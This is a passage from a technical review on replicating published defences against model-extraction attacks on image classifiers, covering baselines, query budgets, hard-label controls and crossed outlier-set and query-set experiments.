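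$P$ is the distribution of the training data, and $\tilde P$ is the same data after random cropping, flipping, distortion, recolouring and conversion to grey. $L$ measures how much two answers differ, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The maximum over $f_s$ represents the clone matching $d$ as closely as possible on the transformed images. Training alternates between several updates of the clone and one update of $d$, which moves $d$'s answers away from the clone's while keeping them close to those of $f_t$ on clean images. The owner trains $d$ this way with three network designs and returns the average of their answers.

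MISLEADER uses transformed training images in place of an outlier set, so it needs attack queries to fall near those images. Cheng and colleagues expect the transformations to vary the data in ways that attackers' queries also do, but a generator's output or pictures from an unrelated dataset may look nothing like a recoloured photo. Their theory gives limited help. The first theorem bounds the error from training on a finite sample, in the simplified case where attack queries come from the same distribution as honest ones. The second bounds how much a data-free clone's error can differ between generated and real inputs.

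The formula also differs from the original aim, which is to reduce the clone's agreement with the original classifier $f_t$. It optimises the clone's agreement with the replacement $d$ instead. Lower agreement with $d$ usually means lower agreement with $f_t$, but a clone could match $d$ poorly and still learn much of $f_t$'s behaviour.

The defence may also make the model worse for honest users, who do send cropped, tilted and badly coloured photos. The first term preserves agreement only on clean training images, and the second makes $d$ harder to imitate on the transformed ones. Cheng and colleagues measured utility on clean test sets, where the defended model did slightly better than the original. A replicator could test the effect on honest users in an afternoon by applying the same transformations to the test set. Cheng and colleagues also report lower clone accuracy than with earlier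 defences in most settings, though some of the differences are small.

### Outlier sets and query sets side by side

The table lists the data used in the original experiments. For the three defences with a real outlier set, the queries listed are those used by KnockoffNets. The same papers also include experiments with JBDA, whose queries start from the victim's own training images and so have little in common with any of the outlier sets.

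For the flower classifier, tests of the EDM used the same two datasets as tests of Adaptive Misinformation, but with their roles swapped. The EDM was trained with ImageNet as auxiliary data, and the attacker queried it with indoor scenes (Indoor67). Results from the two original papers therefore differ in both the auxiliary data and the attacker's queries.

| Defence and victim's data | Outlier set | Query sets | Overlap |
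|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi: MNIST, FashionMNIST | KMNIST | EMNIST letters; EMNIST | Same image format, all handwriting |
| Adaptive Misinformation: CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 | Everyday photos, some shared categories |
| Adaptive Misinformation: Flowers-17 | Indoor67 | ImageNet-1k | Partial: ImageNet includes indoor objects |
| EDM, Kariyappa and colleagues: MNIST | KMNIST | FashionMNIST | Same format, different content |
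| EDM: FashionMNIST | KMNIST | MNIST | Same format, all handwriting |
| EDM: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | Same source: both query sets are subsets of the outlier collection |
| EDM: Flowers-17 | ImageNet-1k | Indoor67 | Partial: ImageNet includes indoor objects |
| InI, *Isolation and Induction*: MNIST, FashionMNIST | KMNIST | EMNIST letters; EMNIST | Same format, all handwriting |
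| InI: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | Everyday photos, some shared categories |
| MeCo, Wang and colleagues | None; shifted training images simulate honest users | Generated images; also KnockoffNets and JBDA | No outlier set; protection weakens as queries near the training data |
| AAUG, Wang and colleagues | Simulated out-of-distribution data | Generated images | Depends on how well the simulation matches the generator |
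| SAME, Xie and colleagues: MNIST, CIFAR-10 | None | EMNIST digits; CIFAR-100; also JBDA and generated images | No outlier set; EMNIST digits show the same classes as the victim's data |
| ADD, Mei and colleagues: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-17 | None | FashionMNIST; MNIST; CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10; Indoor67; also generated images | No outlier set; same KnockoffNets query sets as the EDM |
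| MISLEADER, Cheng and colleagues: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | None; transformed training images stand in for queries | Generated images; also KnockoffNets with data similar to the training set | Stand-in queries come from the victim's own data |

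## Repeating the published experiment and choosing the undefended baseline

The clone gap is the difference between how well an attack clones the undefended victim and how well it clones the defended one, so a replicator needs to get both numbers right, starting with the undefended one. If the replicated attack is much weaker than the published one, the clone of the undefended victim is already poor and the defence can do little to make it worse. If the attack is much stronger, the defence may fail against an attack it was never tested on. Either way, the replicator has learned little about the published claim.

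The replicator obtains the code and data, fixes the settings, trains the victim, attacks it without the defence, and only then adds the defence. They compare the result with the published figure at each stage, because a mismatch is much easier to trace before the next stage adds its own. For Adaptive Misinformation, the victim is easy to check because Kariyappa and Qureshi report accuracies of 99.4 per cent on MNIST, 91.5 on FashionMNIST, 93.6 on CIFAR-10 and 98.2 on Flowers-17. Their clone accuracies mostly appear as points on graphs, so a replicator has to read them off the curves or ask the authors.

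### Getting the code to run

In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to re-run a range of published attacks and defences relevant to models running on phones and other devices. They looked for code in each paper and on the site Papers With Code, and wrote to the authors if the work was new. Two graduate students in cybersecurity then had up to a week to reproduce each project's published results. Most failures came from missing modules, dead links to models or data, and old package versions that clash with current hardware. Projects released more than five years earlier were the hardest to reproduce. Adaptive Misinformation dates from 2019 and the Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM) from 2021, so both are now about that age or older.

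Newer code can take a lot of computing to run. Tang and colleagues estimate that reproducing the main results of their defence, ModelGuard, takes 800 hours of computing and 100 gigabytes of disk space. It also requires eight image datasets and version 1.7 of PyTorch, the software library used to train the networks. They explain how to cut each of the four scripts from over 200 hours to under 20 by running fewer attacks and defences. Their example of a shortened run still includes the undefended victim, which should be among the last things a replicator drops to save time.

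### Settings that change the clone's accuracy

Papers often leave out settings that a replicator needs. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers that attack image classifiers. Only 7 state whether the victim started from random weights or from weights pre-trained on another dataset, usually ImageNet, and only 18 state this for the clone. Six leave out at least some information about the victim's architecture, and four do not give the clone's architecture for every dataset. Defence papers run the same attacks, and there is little reason to expect them to report more fully.

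They recommend stating what data the attacker has, what the victim returns, whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture, which models are pre-trained and on what, and how many queries the attacker may send. Ideally, the query budget includes any images that the victim labels for validation. An attacker who sends 50,000 images and holds out 5,000 to decide when to stop training has trained on only 45,000. To compare with earlier work, they suggest attacking the same victim or one trained to about the same accuracy.

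*Attackers Can Do Better* gives an idea of how much these settings matter. It tests 180 versions of the attack, all with hard labels, against each of three CIFAR-10 victims. One victim is SimpleNet, a small network with 91.8 per cent accuracy. The other two are ResNet-34s, a larger design. The one trained from random weights reached 93.6 per cent, and the one that started from ImageNet weights reached 97.1 per cent.

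The query budget strongly affects the clone's accuracy. When a SimpleNet clone copied the SimpleNet victim using CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent with 1,000 queries to 90.3 per cent with 45,000. A ResNet-18 clone reached 82.2 per cent with just 1,000 queries. That 32-point difference could come from the architecture, the starting weights or both, because the ResNet-18 started from ImageNet weights and the SimpleNet did not. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 clones, which both started from ImageNet weights, differed by about a point at most against this victim, and which did better depended on the budget.

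Pre-training can even make a clone more accurate than its victim. A ResNet-34 clone that started from ImageNet weights reached 96.3 per cent accuracy by copying the SimpleNet victim, which reached 91.8 per cent. A replicator who starts the clone from random weights when the original experiment used ImageNet weights is probably running a much weaker attack, even if every other setting matches.

Whether the victim was pre-trained also affects the undefended baseline. On test images, SimpleNet clones trained on 45,000 generated images agreed about 68 per cent of the time with each of the two victims trained from scratch, but only 51 per cent of the time with the pre-trained victim. If the published experiment used a ResNet-34 trained from scratch and a replicator downloads a pre-trained one to save time, the undefended attack could lose about 17 points of agreement.

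Pre-training data can also overlap with auxiliary data. To strengthen the attack, Kariyappa and Qureshi gave each clone the same architecture as its victim and started the ResNet-18 clones from ImageNet weights. But ImageNet was also the outlier set for their CIFAR-10 victim and the query set for their flower victim. The CIFAR-10 clone had therefore been pre-trained on the images on which the defender taught the victim to be unsure. This may not affect the result, but replacing the outlier set does not remove ImageNet from the experiment, because the clone still starts from ImageNet weights.

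Attacks within one paper can have very different query budgets. Kariyappa and Qureshi gave KnockoffNets 50,000 queries. Their version of JBDA started from 150 images and ran six rounds, each adding an altered copy of every image so far, which comes to 9,600 images if the set doubles every time.

Papers also use different stopping rules. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the KnockoffNets clones for a fixed 50 epochs (passes through the data), while Tang and colleagues took the clone's best test accuracy at any point in training. The best accuracy in a training run is never lower than the final accuracy, so comparing figures obtained under different rules can create a clone gap where there is none.

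### Repeating KnockoffNets without a defence

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, set out to reproduce the KnockoffNets attack before studying its limits. They rebuilt three of the original victim models by fine-tuning pre-trained ResNet-34 networks on Caltech256 (photos of 256 kinds of object), CUBS (200 species of bird) and Diabetic5 (retina images with five grades of eye disease). The attacker sent 100,000 ImageNet photos to the victim, received soft labels and fine-tuned another pre-trained ResNet-34 on the labelled photos.

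The first version of the paper and a revision from December 2019 give different clone accuracies. The table shows both next to those in the original KnockoffNets paper. The figures in brackets are each clone's accuracy divided by its victim's.

| Victim's data | Victim, original | Victim, Atli and colleagues | Clone, original | Clone, first version | Clone, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 78.8% | 74.6% | 75.4% (0.96) | 68.5% (0.92) | 72.2% (0.97) |
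| CUBS | 76.5% | 77.2% | 68.0% (0.89) | 54.8% (0.71) | 70.9% (0.92) |
| Diabetic5 | 58.1% | 71.1% | 47.7% (0.82) | 59.3% (0.83) | 53.5% (0.75) |

In the first version, the bird clone fell 13 points short of the published result. Atli and colleagues had trained the clones with a learning rate of 0.1 for 200 epochs. When contacted, the original authors confirmed that the set-up was consistent with their own, so Atli and colleagues suspected the particular sample of ImageNet photos. For the revision they trained the clones with a learning rate of 0.01 for 100 epochs, and the bird clone reached 70.9 per cent, better than the published result.

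The learning rate looks like the likelier cause. In the first version, Atli and colleagues had varied the batch size, the number of images the network sees before each update of its weights. The bird clone's accuracy was 41.2 per cent with 16 images per batch, 54.8 with the 64 that the original paper recommends, and 68.7 with 256. Larger batches make the updates less noisy, much as a smaller learning rate does, so both results would make sense if 0.1 was too high for fine-tuning. But no single recipe suited every victim. The revised recipe made the Diabetic5 clone worse, and raising the batch size from 128 to 256 cut a traffic-sign clone's accuracy from 94.7 per cent to 72.6.

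One team, running one attack on one victim, got clone accuracies 16 points apart, and many published clone gaps are smaller than that. Suppose a replicator used the first recipe, added a defence to the bird classifier and measured a clone at 52 per cent. The gap would be 16 points from the published baseline of 68.0 per cent, but less than 3 from the replicator's own baseline of 54.8. A replicator should always subtract a new result from their own baseline rather than the published one, even when the original authors have approved the set-up.

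The victims differ too, so Atli and colleagues also report the ratio of each clone's accuracy to its victim's. For two of the three datasets, the ratio and the raw accuracy change in opposite directions. The revised Caltech256 clone is 3.2 points less accurate than the original but recovers slightly more of its victim's accuracy. The revised Diabetic5 clone is 5.8 points more accurate but recovers less, because the new victim is 13 points better than the old one. Atli and colleagues had processed the retina images to even out the five grades, which may partly explain the difference between the victims.

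Ratios of clone accuracy to victim accuracy also have a weakness when there are few classes. Guessing among five equally common grades gives an accuracy of 20 per cent, which is a ratio of 0.34 for a victim at 58.1 per cent but only 0.28 for a victim at 71.1 per cent. The ratio therefore makes a clone of a weak victim look better than it is. It is safest to report both measures and, if possible, to train the victim until it matches the published accuracy, which removes the problem.

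Some figures in the revision also look out of date. Its main comparison gives 88.2 per cent accuracy for the CIFAR-10 clone, but a separate comparison of soft and hard labels gives 71.1 per cent for what should be the same soft-label clone. Every figure in the soft-and-hard comparison matches the first version, so Atli and colleagues almost certainly carried it over without re-running it. Under the old recipe, hard labels reduced the clone's accuracy from 71.1 to 53.6 per cent. Their effect under the better recipe remains unknown, and subtracting 53.6 from 88.2 would not measure it because those two clones were trained differently.

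A comparison of query sets in the first version has a similar problem. An attacker who sent Bing photos of the same 256 kinds of object got a Caltech256 clone with 71.1 per cent accuracy, against 68.5 per cent for an attacker who sent ImageNet photos. Atli and colleagues concluded that related photos make the attack far more effective. But they had tuned the batch size and number of epochs for the Bing clone, while the 68.5 per cent came from the untuned recipe. With a batch size of 256, the ImageNet clone reached 71.8 per cent, so the tuning could account for the whole difference. A defence can gain a false advantage in the same way if researchers tune it carefully and leave the baseline on default settings.

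The table below is a checklist of settings to record. The examples show how much a setting can change clone accuracy, though in some of them more than one thing changed.

| Setting | What to record | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Architecture, starting weights, test accuracy | ResNet-18 clones trained on 45,000 images from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10, reached 87.6, 89.4 and 91.4 per cent against victims at 91.8, 93.6 and 97.1 (*Attackers Can Do Better*) |
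| Clone's starting point | Architecture, starting weights, pre-training dataset | With 1,000 queries, 50.3 per cent for a SimpleNet from scratch and 82.2 for a pre-trained ResNet-18 (*Attackers Can Do Better*) |
| Query set | Source, and overlap with the outlier set, the pre-training data and the victim's data | 95.3 per cent with CIFAR-10 images, 87.6 with CINIC-10 and 78.9 with generated images (*Attackers Can Do Better*) |
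| Query budget | All queries, including those for validation | 50.3 per cent with 1,000 queries, 90.3 with 45,000 (*Attackers Can Do Better*) |
| Label type | Soft, hard, or only the top few probabilities | 54.8 per cent with soft labels and 18.0 with hard labels for the bird clone, under the old recipe (Atli and colleagues) |
| Clone's training | Learning rate, epochs, batch size | 66.7 per cent with a batch size of 16 and 85.4 with 256 for the CIFAR-10 clone (Atli and colleagues) |
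| Stopping rule | Last epoch or best epoch, and which images decide | A clone scored 93.3 per cent on the attacker's generated validation images and 78.9 on the real test set (*Attackers Can Do Better*) |
| Defence | Threshold or weight, and the victim's accuracy at that setting | Each setting gives a different point on the trade-off between clone accuracy and utility |

### Re-runs of published defences

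Stand-alone replications of defences trained on outliers seem to be very rare and may not exist, although student theses and reports from reproducibility challenges are easy to miss. Most of the independent evidence comes from papers that introduce a new defence and re-run older ones for comparison.

*Isolation and Induction*, for example, re-runs both Adaptive Misinformation and the EDM. These re-runs produced the MNIST clone that did better under JBDA against Adaptive Misinformation than against no defence. *MisGUIDE* (2024) proposes a defence against data-free attacks and also compares it with Adaptive Misinformation and an undefended victim. It takes its attack settings from the papers that introduced the attacks, except that the clones train with a batch size of 2,048, which is a significant change given Atli and colleagues' experience with batch sizes. The comparison may still be fair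 if every victim faces the same attack, but the clone accuracies in *MisGUIDE* are not comparable with those in the attack papers.

Researchers who re-run a competitor's older defence often leave it at its default settings, while they know their own defence well and have a reason to tune it. A common protocol reduces this problem. Tang and colleagues run all their defences against the same attacks and report the highest clone accuracy that any attack achieves, which is the right figure for an owner who cannot choose the attacker. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* follows this protocol in a comparison of eight defences on CIFAR-10, including Adaptive Misinformation. A replicator should check which entries in such a table come from new runs before counting it as a second confirmation.

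Nayan and colleagues had no defence of their own to promote. They list five defences against query-based extraction. Four had public code, and all four met their standard for reproduction: Adaptive Misinformation, Prediction Poisoning, a query detector called PRADA, and Mazeika and colleagues' defence.

They then used KnockoffNets to attack victims defended by Adaptive Misinformation or Prediction Poisoning. Each defence lowered the victim's accuracy by less than 1 point. Prediction Poisoning gave lower clone accuracy overall, and Adaptive Misinformation needed less computation. Kariyappa and Qureshi had found the opposite ranking on clone accuracy, with Adaptive Misinformation giving the less accurate clone on all four datasets at equal victim accuracy. But Nayan and colleagues do not tabulate the clone accuracies, so it's unclear whether the ranking changed or they compared the two defences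 at different points on their trade-off curves.

Nayan and colleagues had also collected about 3,000 distinct models from Android apps. Both defences worked on their authors' sample models, but the code gave errors when loading models from the apps because it needed a missing log file. This software problem doesn't show whether either defence would protect those models, but it does limit what "reproduced" means here. The instructions that Nayan and colleagues published allow about 5 hours of computing for all their re-run projects together, compared with Tang and colleagues' 800 hours for ModelGuard alone. Five hours is enough to show that code runs and gives plausible results, but probably not to redraw the trade-off curves.

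### Which victim counts as undefended

Some defences include special training for the victim, so it is not always clear what counts as an undefended victim. A replicator can switch off Adaptive Misinformation's detector and its source of false answers, but the remaining victim has still been trained to give low-confidence predictions on outliers.

Kariyappa and Qureshi ran into this problem in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. In one version they removed the detector, replaced the switch with a fixed mixture of true and false answers, and trained the victim without outlier exposure. With no false answers in the mixture, this victim is an ordinary classifier, and its FashionMNIST clone reached 65.87 per cent. Their standard victim was trained with outlier exposure. When they left it undefended, it also returned its true answers to every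 query, but its clone reached only 39.47 per cent. They attribute the difference to outlier exposure, which leaves the clone less to learn from the victim's answers.

Both figures are labelled "undefended", but the clone gap changes by 26.4 points depending on which is used as the baseline. If the full defence held the clone at 30 per cent, the gap would be 9.5 points against the victim with outlier exposure and 35.9 against the ordinary victim. If it left the clone at 45 per cent, it would seem to help the attacker by 5.5 points on the first baseline and to protect the model by 20.9 on the second.

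An owner deciding whether to adopt the defence should compare it with the ordinary victim, because that is the model they would otherwise deploy. To test whether the detector and the false answers have any effect, the right baseline is the victim trained with outlier exposure. A paper that reports only this second comparison understates what the whole package achieves, at least against soft-label attacks. If it reports only the comparison with the ordinary victim, it can credit the false answers with an effect that comes mostly from training on outliers. This matters for replication because the effect of training on outliers probably depends on how closely the attacker's images resemble them. Here, both the outlier set and the query set consist of small grey images of handwriting.

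The same question arises when comparing Adaptive Misinformation with other defences. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's flower experiment, the clone was 49 points more accurate against Prediction Poisoning than against Adaptive Misinformation. A replicator should also run Prediction Poisoning on a victim trained with outlier exposure. If that clone is also much less accurate, much of the difference comes from the training rather than the false answers.

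A replicator therefore needs several victims, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Victim to attack | What comparing it with the full defence shows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, soft labels | The total effect of the defence |
| Ordinary training, hard labels only | Whether the defence beats the simplest alternative |
| Training on outliers, no detector or false answers | What the detector and the false answers add |
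| Ordinary training, accuracy lowered to match the defended victim | Whether the gap comes merely from a worse victim |

Other defences have different partial versions. For the EDM, the natural one is an ordinary ensemble of the same size, which Kariyappa and colleagues included. Kariyappa and Qureshi also tested their defence with an untrained network supplying the false answers. This made the trade-off on MNIST worse, so the network they had trained to give wrong answers contributes something.

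### Matching utility

Reporting a clone's accuracy without the victim's can mislead readers. Nayan and colleagues describe Adaptive Misinformation as keeping the protected model's accuracy high while reducing the clone's to 14.3 per cent. That clone accuracy comes from the setting that lowered the protected flower classifier's accuracy by about 7 points, which most owners would not consider a minor loss.

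Defences are comparable only at the same victim accuracy, and a replicator's settings will rarely reproduce the published figure exactly. Suppose a paper reports a clone accuracy of 38 per cent at a victim accuracy of 91 per cent, while the replicator measures clone accuracies of 50 per cent with the victim at 92 per cent and 30 per cent with the victim at 90 per cent. Interpolating between the replicator's two points gives a clone accuracy of 40 per cent at a victim accuracy of 91 per cent, which nearly agrees with the published result. Adjusting the defence's threshold until the victim reaches 91 per cent, then running the attack there, is better still.

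The undefended victim is harder to match, because it is usually more accurate than the defended one. Some of the gap between their clones may therefore come from the defended victim's lower accuracy. *Attackers Can Do Better* gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be, although its victims also differed in architecture and pre-training. When the attacker sent original CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 clones reached 95.3 to 95.4 per cent accuracy whichever victim they copied. When it sent CINIC-10 images, the clone of the best victim was 3.9 points more accurate than the clone of the worst, and the victims themselves were 5.4 points apart.

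If the same proportion held for the flower classifier, a loss of 7 points in the victim would lower the clone's accuracy by about 5 points. That is far too little to explain a 49-point difference between two defences, but it is as large as many of the smaller gaps in this literature. For those, it makes sense to add an undefended victim with the same accuracy as the defended one, for instance by training it on fewer images. If its clone is as inaccurate as the defended victim's clone, the defence gives no more protection than a less accurate model would.

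Utility includes accuracy and how much a defence changes the answers, and the measured change depends on which images the replicator uses. Tang and colleagues report the largest $\ell_1$ distance between clean and altered answers in the log of the attacker's queries. That suits a defence that alters all answers in much the same way. Adaptive Misinformation heavily alters its answers to suspicious queries and leaves most others alone, so a large distance on the attacker's queries is intended. To learn what honest users lose, a replicator also has to measure the distance on ordinary test images.

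### Returning only the top class

Returning only the hard label requires no outlier set, detector or extra training, and it does not change the victim's accuracy. Any more complicated defence should do better than this, but many papers compare only with an undefended victim that returns soft labels.

The outcome of this test is predictable for defences that distort the probabilities but never change the top class, because an attacker who discards the probabilities has exactly what a hard-label victim would have returned. So, apart from variation between runs,

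$$\max_{\text{attacks}}\ \text{accuracy of the defended victim's clone}\ \ \ge\ \ \text{accuracy of the hard-label victim's clone}.$$

A defence that leaves the top class unchanged cannot beat the hard-label control. Tang and colleagues use this to save computing time. They run the hard-label attack separately on only two of the defences they test, Adaptive Misinformation and one other, because the rest preserve the top class and would give the same result as the hard-label victim. Consistent with this, Kariyappa and Qureshi found that Deceptive Perturbation, an older defence that preserves the top class, was only marginally better than no defence once the attacker trained on hard labels.

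The experiment is worth running for a defence that sometimes returns a wrong top class, because such a defence can beat the control. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that, for KnockoffNets, training on hard labels gave the attacker a worse clone of a victim with Adaptive Misinformation than training on the full probabilities did. For JBDA, hard labels were better for the attacker at some settings, and Adaptive Misinformation was then only as good as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better. Their ablation doesn't include a hard-label attack on the victim that has only outlier exposure. Outlier exposure need not change which class comes top, so an attacker using hard labels might recover much of the 26.4 points that separated the two undefended clones.

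Hard labels are a more demanding control on some tasks than on others. Under Atli and colleagues' old recipe, they reduced the bird clone's accuracy by 37 points but the traffic-sign clone's by less than 1. They also give little protection from an attacker with the right images. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports clones above 95 per cent in that setting.

The measured benefit of the InI defence depends heavily on the control. On CIFAR-100, its clone gap shrinks from 41 points to 29 once the attacker may choose hard labels. But an undefended victim that returned only hard labels would have held the clone to 27.4 per cent, 5.4 points above the 22.0 per cent for the defended victim.

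This does not make the hard-label service the better product. Returning only "husky" instead of probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 changes the answer by an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.6, and customers who rely on the probabilities lose them entirely. A defence that keeps honest users' probabilities nearly intact could be worth deploying even if its clone accuracy only equals the control's. Showing this requires reporting how much the defence changes the answers honest users receive.

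## Changing the auxiliary data on both sides

A published clone gap usually comes from one outlier set and one query set for each victim. Even an exact repeat of that experiment cannot show how much of the protection depends on that pair. To measure this, a replicator has to train the defence on several outlier sets, attack each version with several query sets, and compute the clone gap for every combination.

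### The crossed design

The smallest useful version of this experiment has two outlier sets, A and B, and three query sets: images from the same source as A, images from the same source as B, and in-distribution images. The queries from A's source must not include images the defender trained on, because the victim may have memorised them. For the same reason, the in-distribution queries should be images that the victim wasn't trained on. Public datasets sometimes supply these, as CINIC-10 does for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

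The replicator trains one ordinary victim and two defended ones, and adjusts the defended ones until their utility matches. The attack then runs against each of the three victims with each of the three query sets, using the same images, budget and training recipe every time. That makes nine clones before any repeats with new seeds. For outlier set $i$ and query set $j$, the clone gap is

$$G_{ij}=u_j-c_{ij},$$

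where $u_j$ and $c_{ij}$ are the accuracies of the clones that copied the undefended and the defended victim. The numbers in the table below are invented.

| | Queries from A | Queries from B | In-distribution queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone accuracy, no defence | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Clone accuracy, outlier set A | 50 | 58 | 89 |
| Clone accuracy, outlier set B | 70 | 42 | 89 |
| **Clone gap, outlier set A** | **30** | **12** | **1** |
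| **Clone gap, outlier set B** | **10** | **28** | **1** |

Each column needs its own baseline. If the replicator subtracted 58 from the baseline for A's queries instead of B's, the gap would be 22 instead of 12, and the defence would seem to carry over to unfamiliar queries much better than it does.

When the queries match the outlier set, the average gap is (30 + 28)/2 = 29 points. When they don't, it is (12 + 10)/2 = 11. The loss from mismatch is therefore 18 points. Written out in clone accuracies, it is

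$$\frac{G_{AA}+G_{BB}}{2}-\frac{G_{AB}+G_{BA}}{2}=\frac{c_{AB}+c_{BA}-c_{AA}-c_{BB}}{2}.$$

The baselines cancel because both gaps in a column use the same one. If the replicator trained the undefended clone badly and it reached 70 per cent on A's queries instead of 80, the gaps in that column would shrink to 20 and 0, but the loss from mismatch would still be 18. The grid can therefore reliably measure dependence on the outlier set even when the baseline is unreliable. Measuring how much the defence protects in absolute terms still requires a correct baseline.

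In this invented case the defence works, but an owner who can't predict the attacker's queries should expect about 11 points of protection, and about 1 point if the attacker has in-distribution images. A paper that used matched data would report 29 points.

If all four out-of-distribution gaps were instead between 25 and 30, the protection would carry over from one source to the other. If outlier set A gave gaps of 30 and 26 while B gave 10 and 28, A would be the better choice, probably because it covers images like B's as well as its own. A column of small gaps may only mean that the attack fails with those queries even without a defence, which the undefended accuracy will show. A negative gap means that the defence helped the attacker. The victim is supposed to answer in-distribution queries normally, so a large gap there, say 10 points, suggests that honest users are getting worse answers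 too.

Results from only two sources may be unrepresentative, so a query set that resembles none of the outlier sets is worth adding. With $m$ outlier sets and $n$ query sets, the grid needs $(m+1)n$ clones, or 20 for three outlier sets and five query sets.

### Single rows from published experiments

Published experiments rarely cover a whole grid, but some cover a row. *Isolation and Induction* used a single outlier set for each victim and tested each victim against both KnockoffNets and JBDA. The table gives the clone gaps calculated from the reported accuracies, for soft labels and ResNet-18 victims.

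| Victim's data and outlier set | Queries | Undefended clone | Gap, Adaptive Misinformation | Gap, EDM | Gap, InI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, KMNIST | EMNIST | 71.6 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| FashionMNIST, KMNIST | JBDA | 71.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | EMNIST letters | 99.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | JBDA | 73.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 79.6 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
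| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | JBDA | 26.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The two FashionMNIST rows are the clearest comparison. The undefended clones were almost equally accurate, so a weak baseline can't explain why the gaps fell from about 50 points to between 0 and 3. But the attacks differ in more than their images, since JBDA also sends far fewer queries and trains the clone in rounds.

The MNIST and FashionMNIST victims share an outlier set, and both receive KnockoffNets queries from EMNIST, yet two of the three defences gave the MNIST victim less than a point of protection. This is probably because Latin letters look like digits (O and 0, S and 5), so an MNIST classifier responds to them much as it does to its own data. Latin letters and Japanese characters are about equally unlike the clothes a FashionMNIST classifier is trained on. Protection seems to depend on whether the queries look more like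 the outliers or the victim's training images, and a replicator can't judge that by comparing only the outlier set with the query set.

The CIFAR-10 row for JBDA provides little evidence either way. A clone that guesses at random among ten classes scores 10 per cent, so no defence could have produced a gap of more than about 16 points there.

The pattern also varies with the network. When the FashionMNIST victim was a VGG-16, InI cut the soft-label JBDA clone from 50.6 to 17.2 per cent, a gap of 33 points, whereas the ResNet-18 showed almost none. Part of that protection disappears if the attacker keeps only the top class. The best clone then reached 57.8 per cent for the undefended VGG-16 and 49.0 for the defended one.

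### How the query set changes the undefended clone

The query set affects the clone a great deal even without a defence, and this limits what the grid can show.

Atli and colleagues deliberately tested a bad choice of auxiliary data by querying their other four victims (general objects, birds, traffic signs and CIFAR-10) with retina images. The clones' accuracies were between 3.9 and 41.9 per cent, compared with between 70.9 and 94.8 per cent when the queries were ImageNet photos. A defence tested with retina queries would have very little accuracy left to remove, so the small gap would not show how good the defence was.

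The trouble with retina images may be that they all look alike to a classifier of birds or cars. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, put this idea to the test. They measured how widely the victim's answers spread over the classes, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{k}\bar p_k\log \bar p_k,\qquad \bar p_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x_n)_k,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability that the victim $f$ gives to class $k$ over the $N$ queries. If the dog-breed classifier answers every cat photo with 0.8 for husky and 0.1 for each of the other breeds, the entropy is 0.64. If its answers divide evenly among the breeds, the entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three classes. (Liu and colleagues describe the measure only as the entropy of the victim's predictions. The averaging is the version in their training loss, and it is the only one that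 fits their figures, because a CIFAR-10 classifier is confident about each CIFAR-10 image and the unaveraged entropy would be close to zero.)

They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.0 per cent accuracy using six query sets.

| Query set | Entropy of the victim's answers | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
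| Images from their own generator | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

An entropy of 1.05 corresponds to answers spread evenly over about three classes, and 2.30 to answers spread evenly over all ten. Faces gave a worse clone than random noise, so realistic images are not enough to produce a good clone. The generated images looked nothing like the training data but did about as well as CIFAR-100. However, the attacker sent 20 million of them, many times the size of any of the real datasets.

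Entropy and clone accuracy are only loosely related. Noise had a higher entropy than house numbers but gave a worse clone. Liu and colleagues also point out an exception, the older data-free attack DFME, which produced a clone with 86.9 per cent accuracy from images with comparatively low entropy. DFME searches for images on which the clone and the victim disagree, so the clone may learn more from each query.

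Atli and colleagues saw a similar effect in individual classes. When they sent 100,000 ImageNet photos to their CIFAR-10 victim, it labelled few of them "deer" or "horse". The clone was 11 percentage points less accurate than the victim on deer and 17 points less accurate on horses, but only 2 points less accurate on cars.

Entropy takes little compute to calculate, so a replicator can check a query set before training any clones. With CelebA as the query set in the experiment above, the undefended clone beat guessing by only 8.4 points, which is the largest clone gap possible in that column. The entropy has to be calculated from the undefended victim's answers, because a defended victim that assigns probability one third to each breed on every cat photo has the maximum entropy, but a clone can learn nothing from its answers.

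### In-distribution queries

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared in-distribution and out-of-distribution queries on a much larger scale in *SECURITYNET*. They collected 910 public image classifiers and ran the attack on 389 of them. In one version, the attacker sent half of the victim's own training set. In the other, the attacker sent a subset of ImageNet to every victim not trained on ImageNet. Each clone was a ResNet-18 trained for 30 epochs.

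Switching to ImageNet lowered the average clone accuracy by 19.0 per cent for CIFAR-10 victims, 21.4 for bird classifiers, 27.8 for SVHN and 41.7 for CIFAR-100. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative decreases. The drop for bird classifiers is surprising, because the ImageNet subset contained many birds and had about 100,000 images, while half the training set had only about 5,000.

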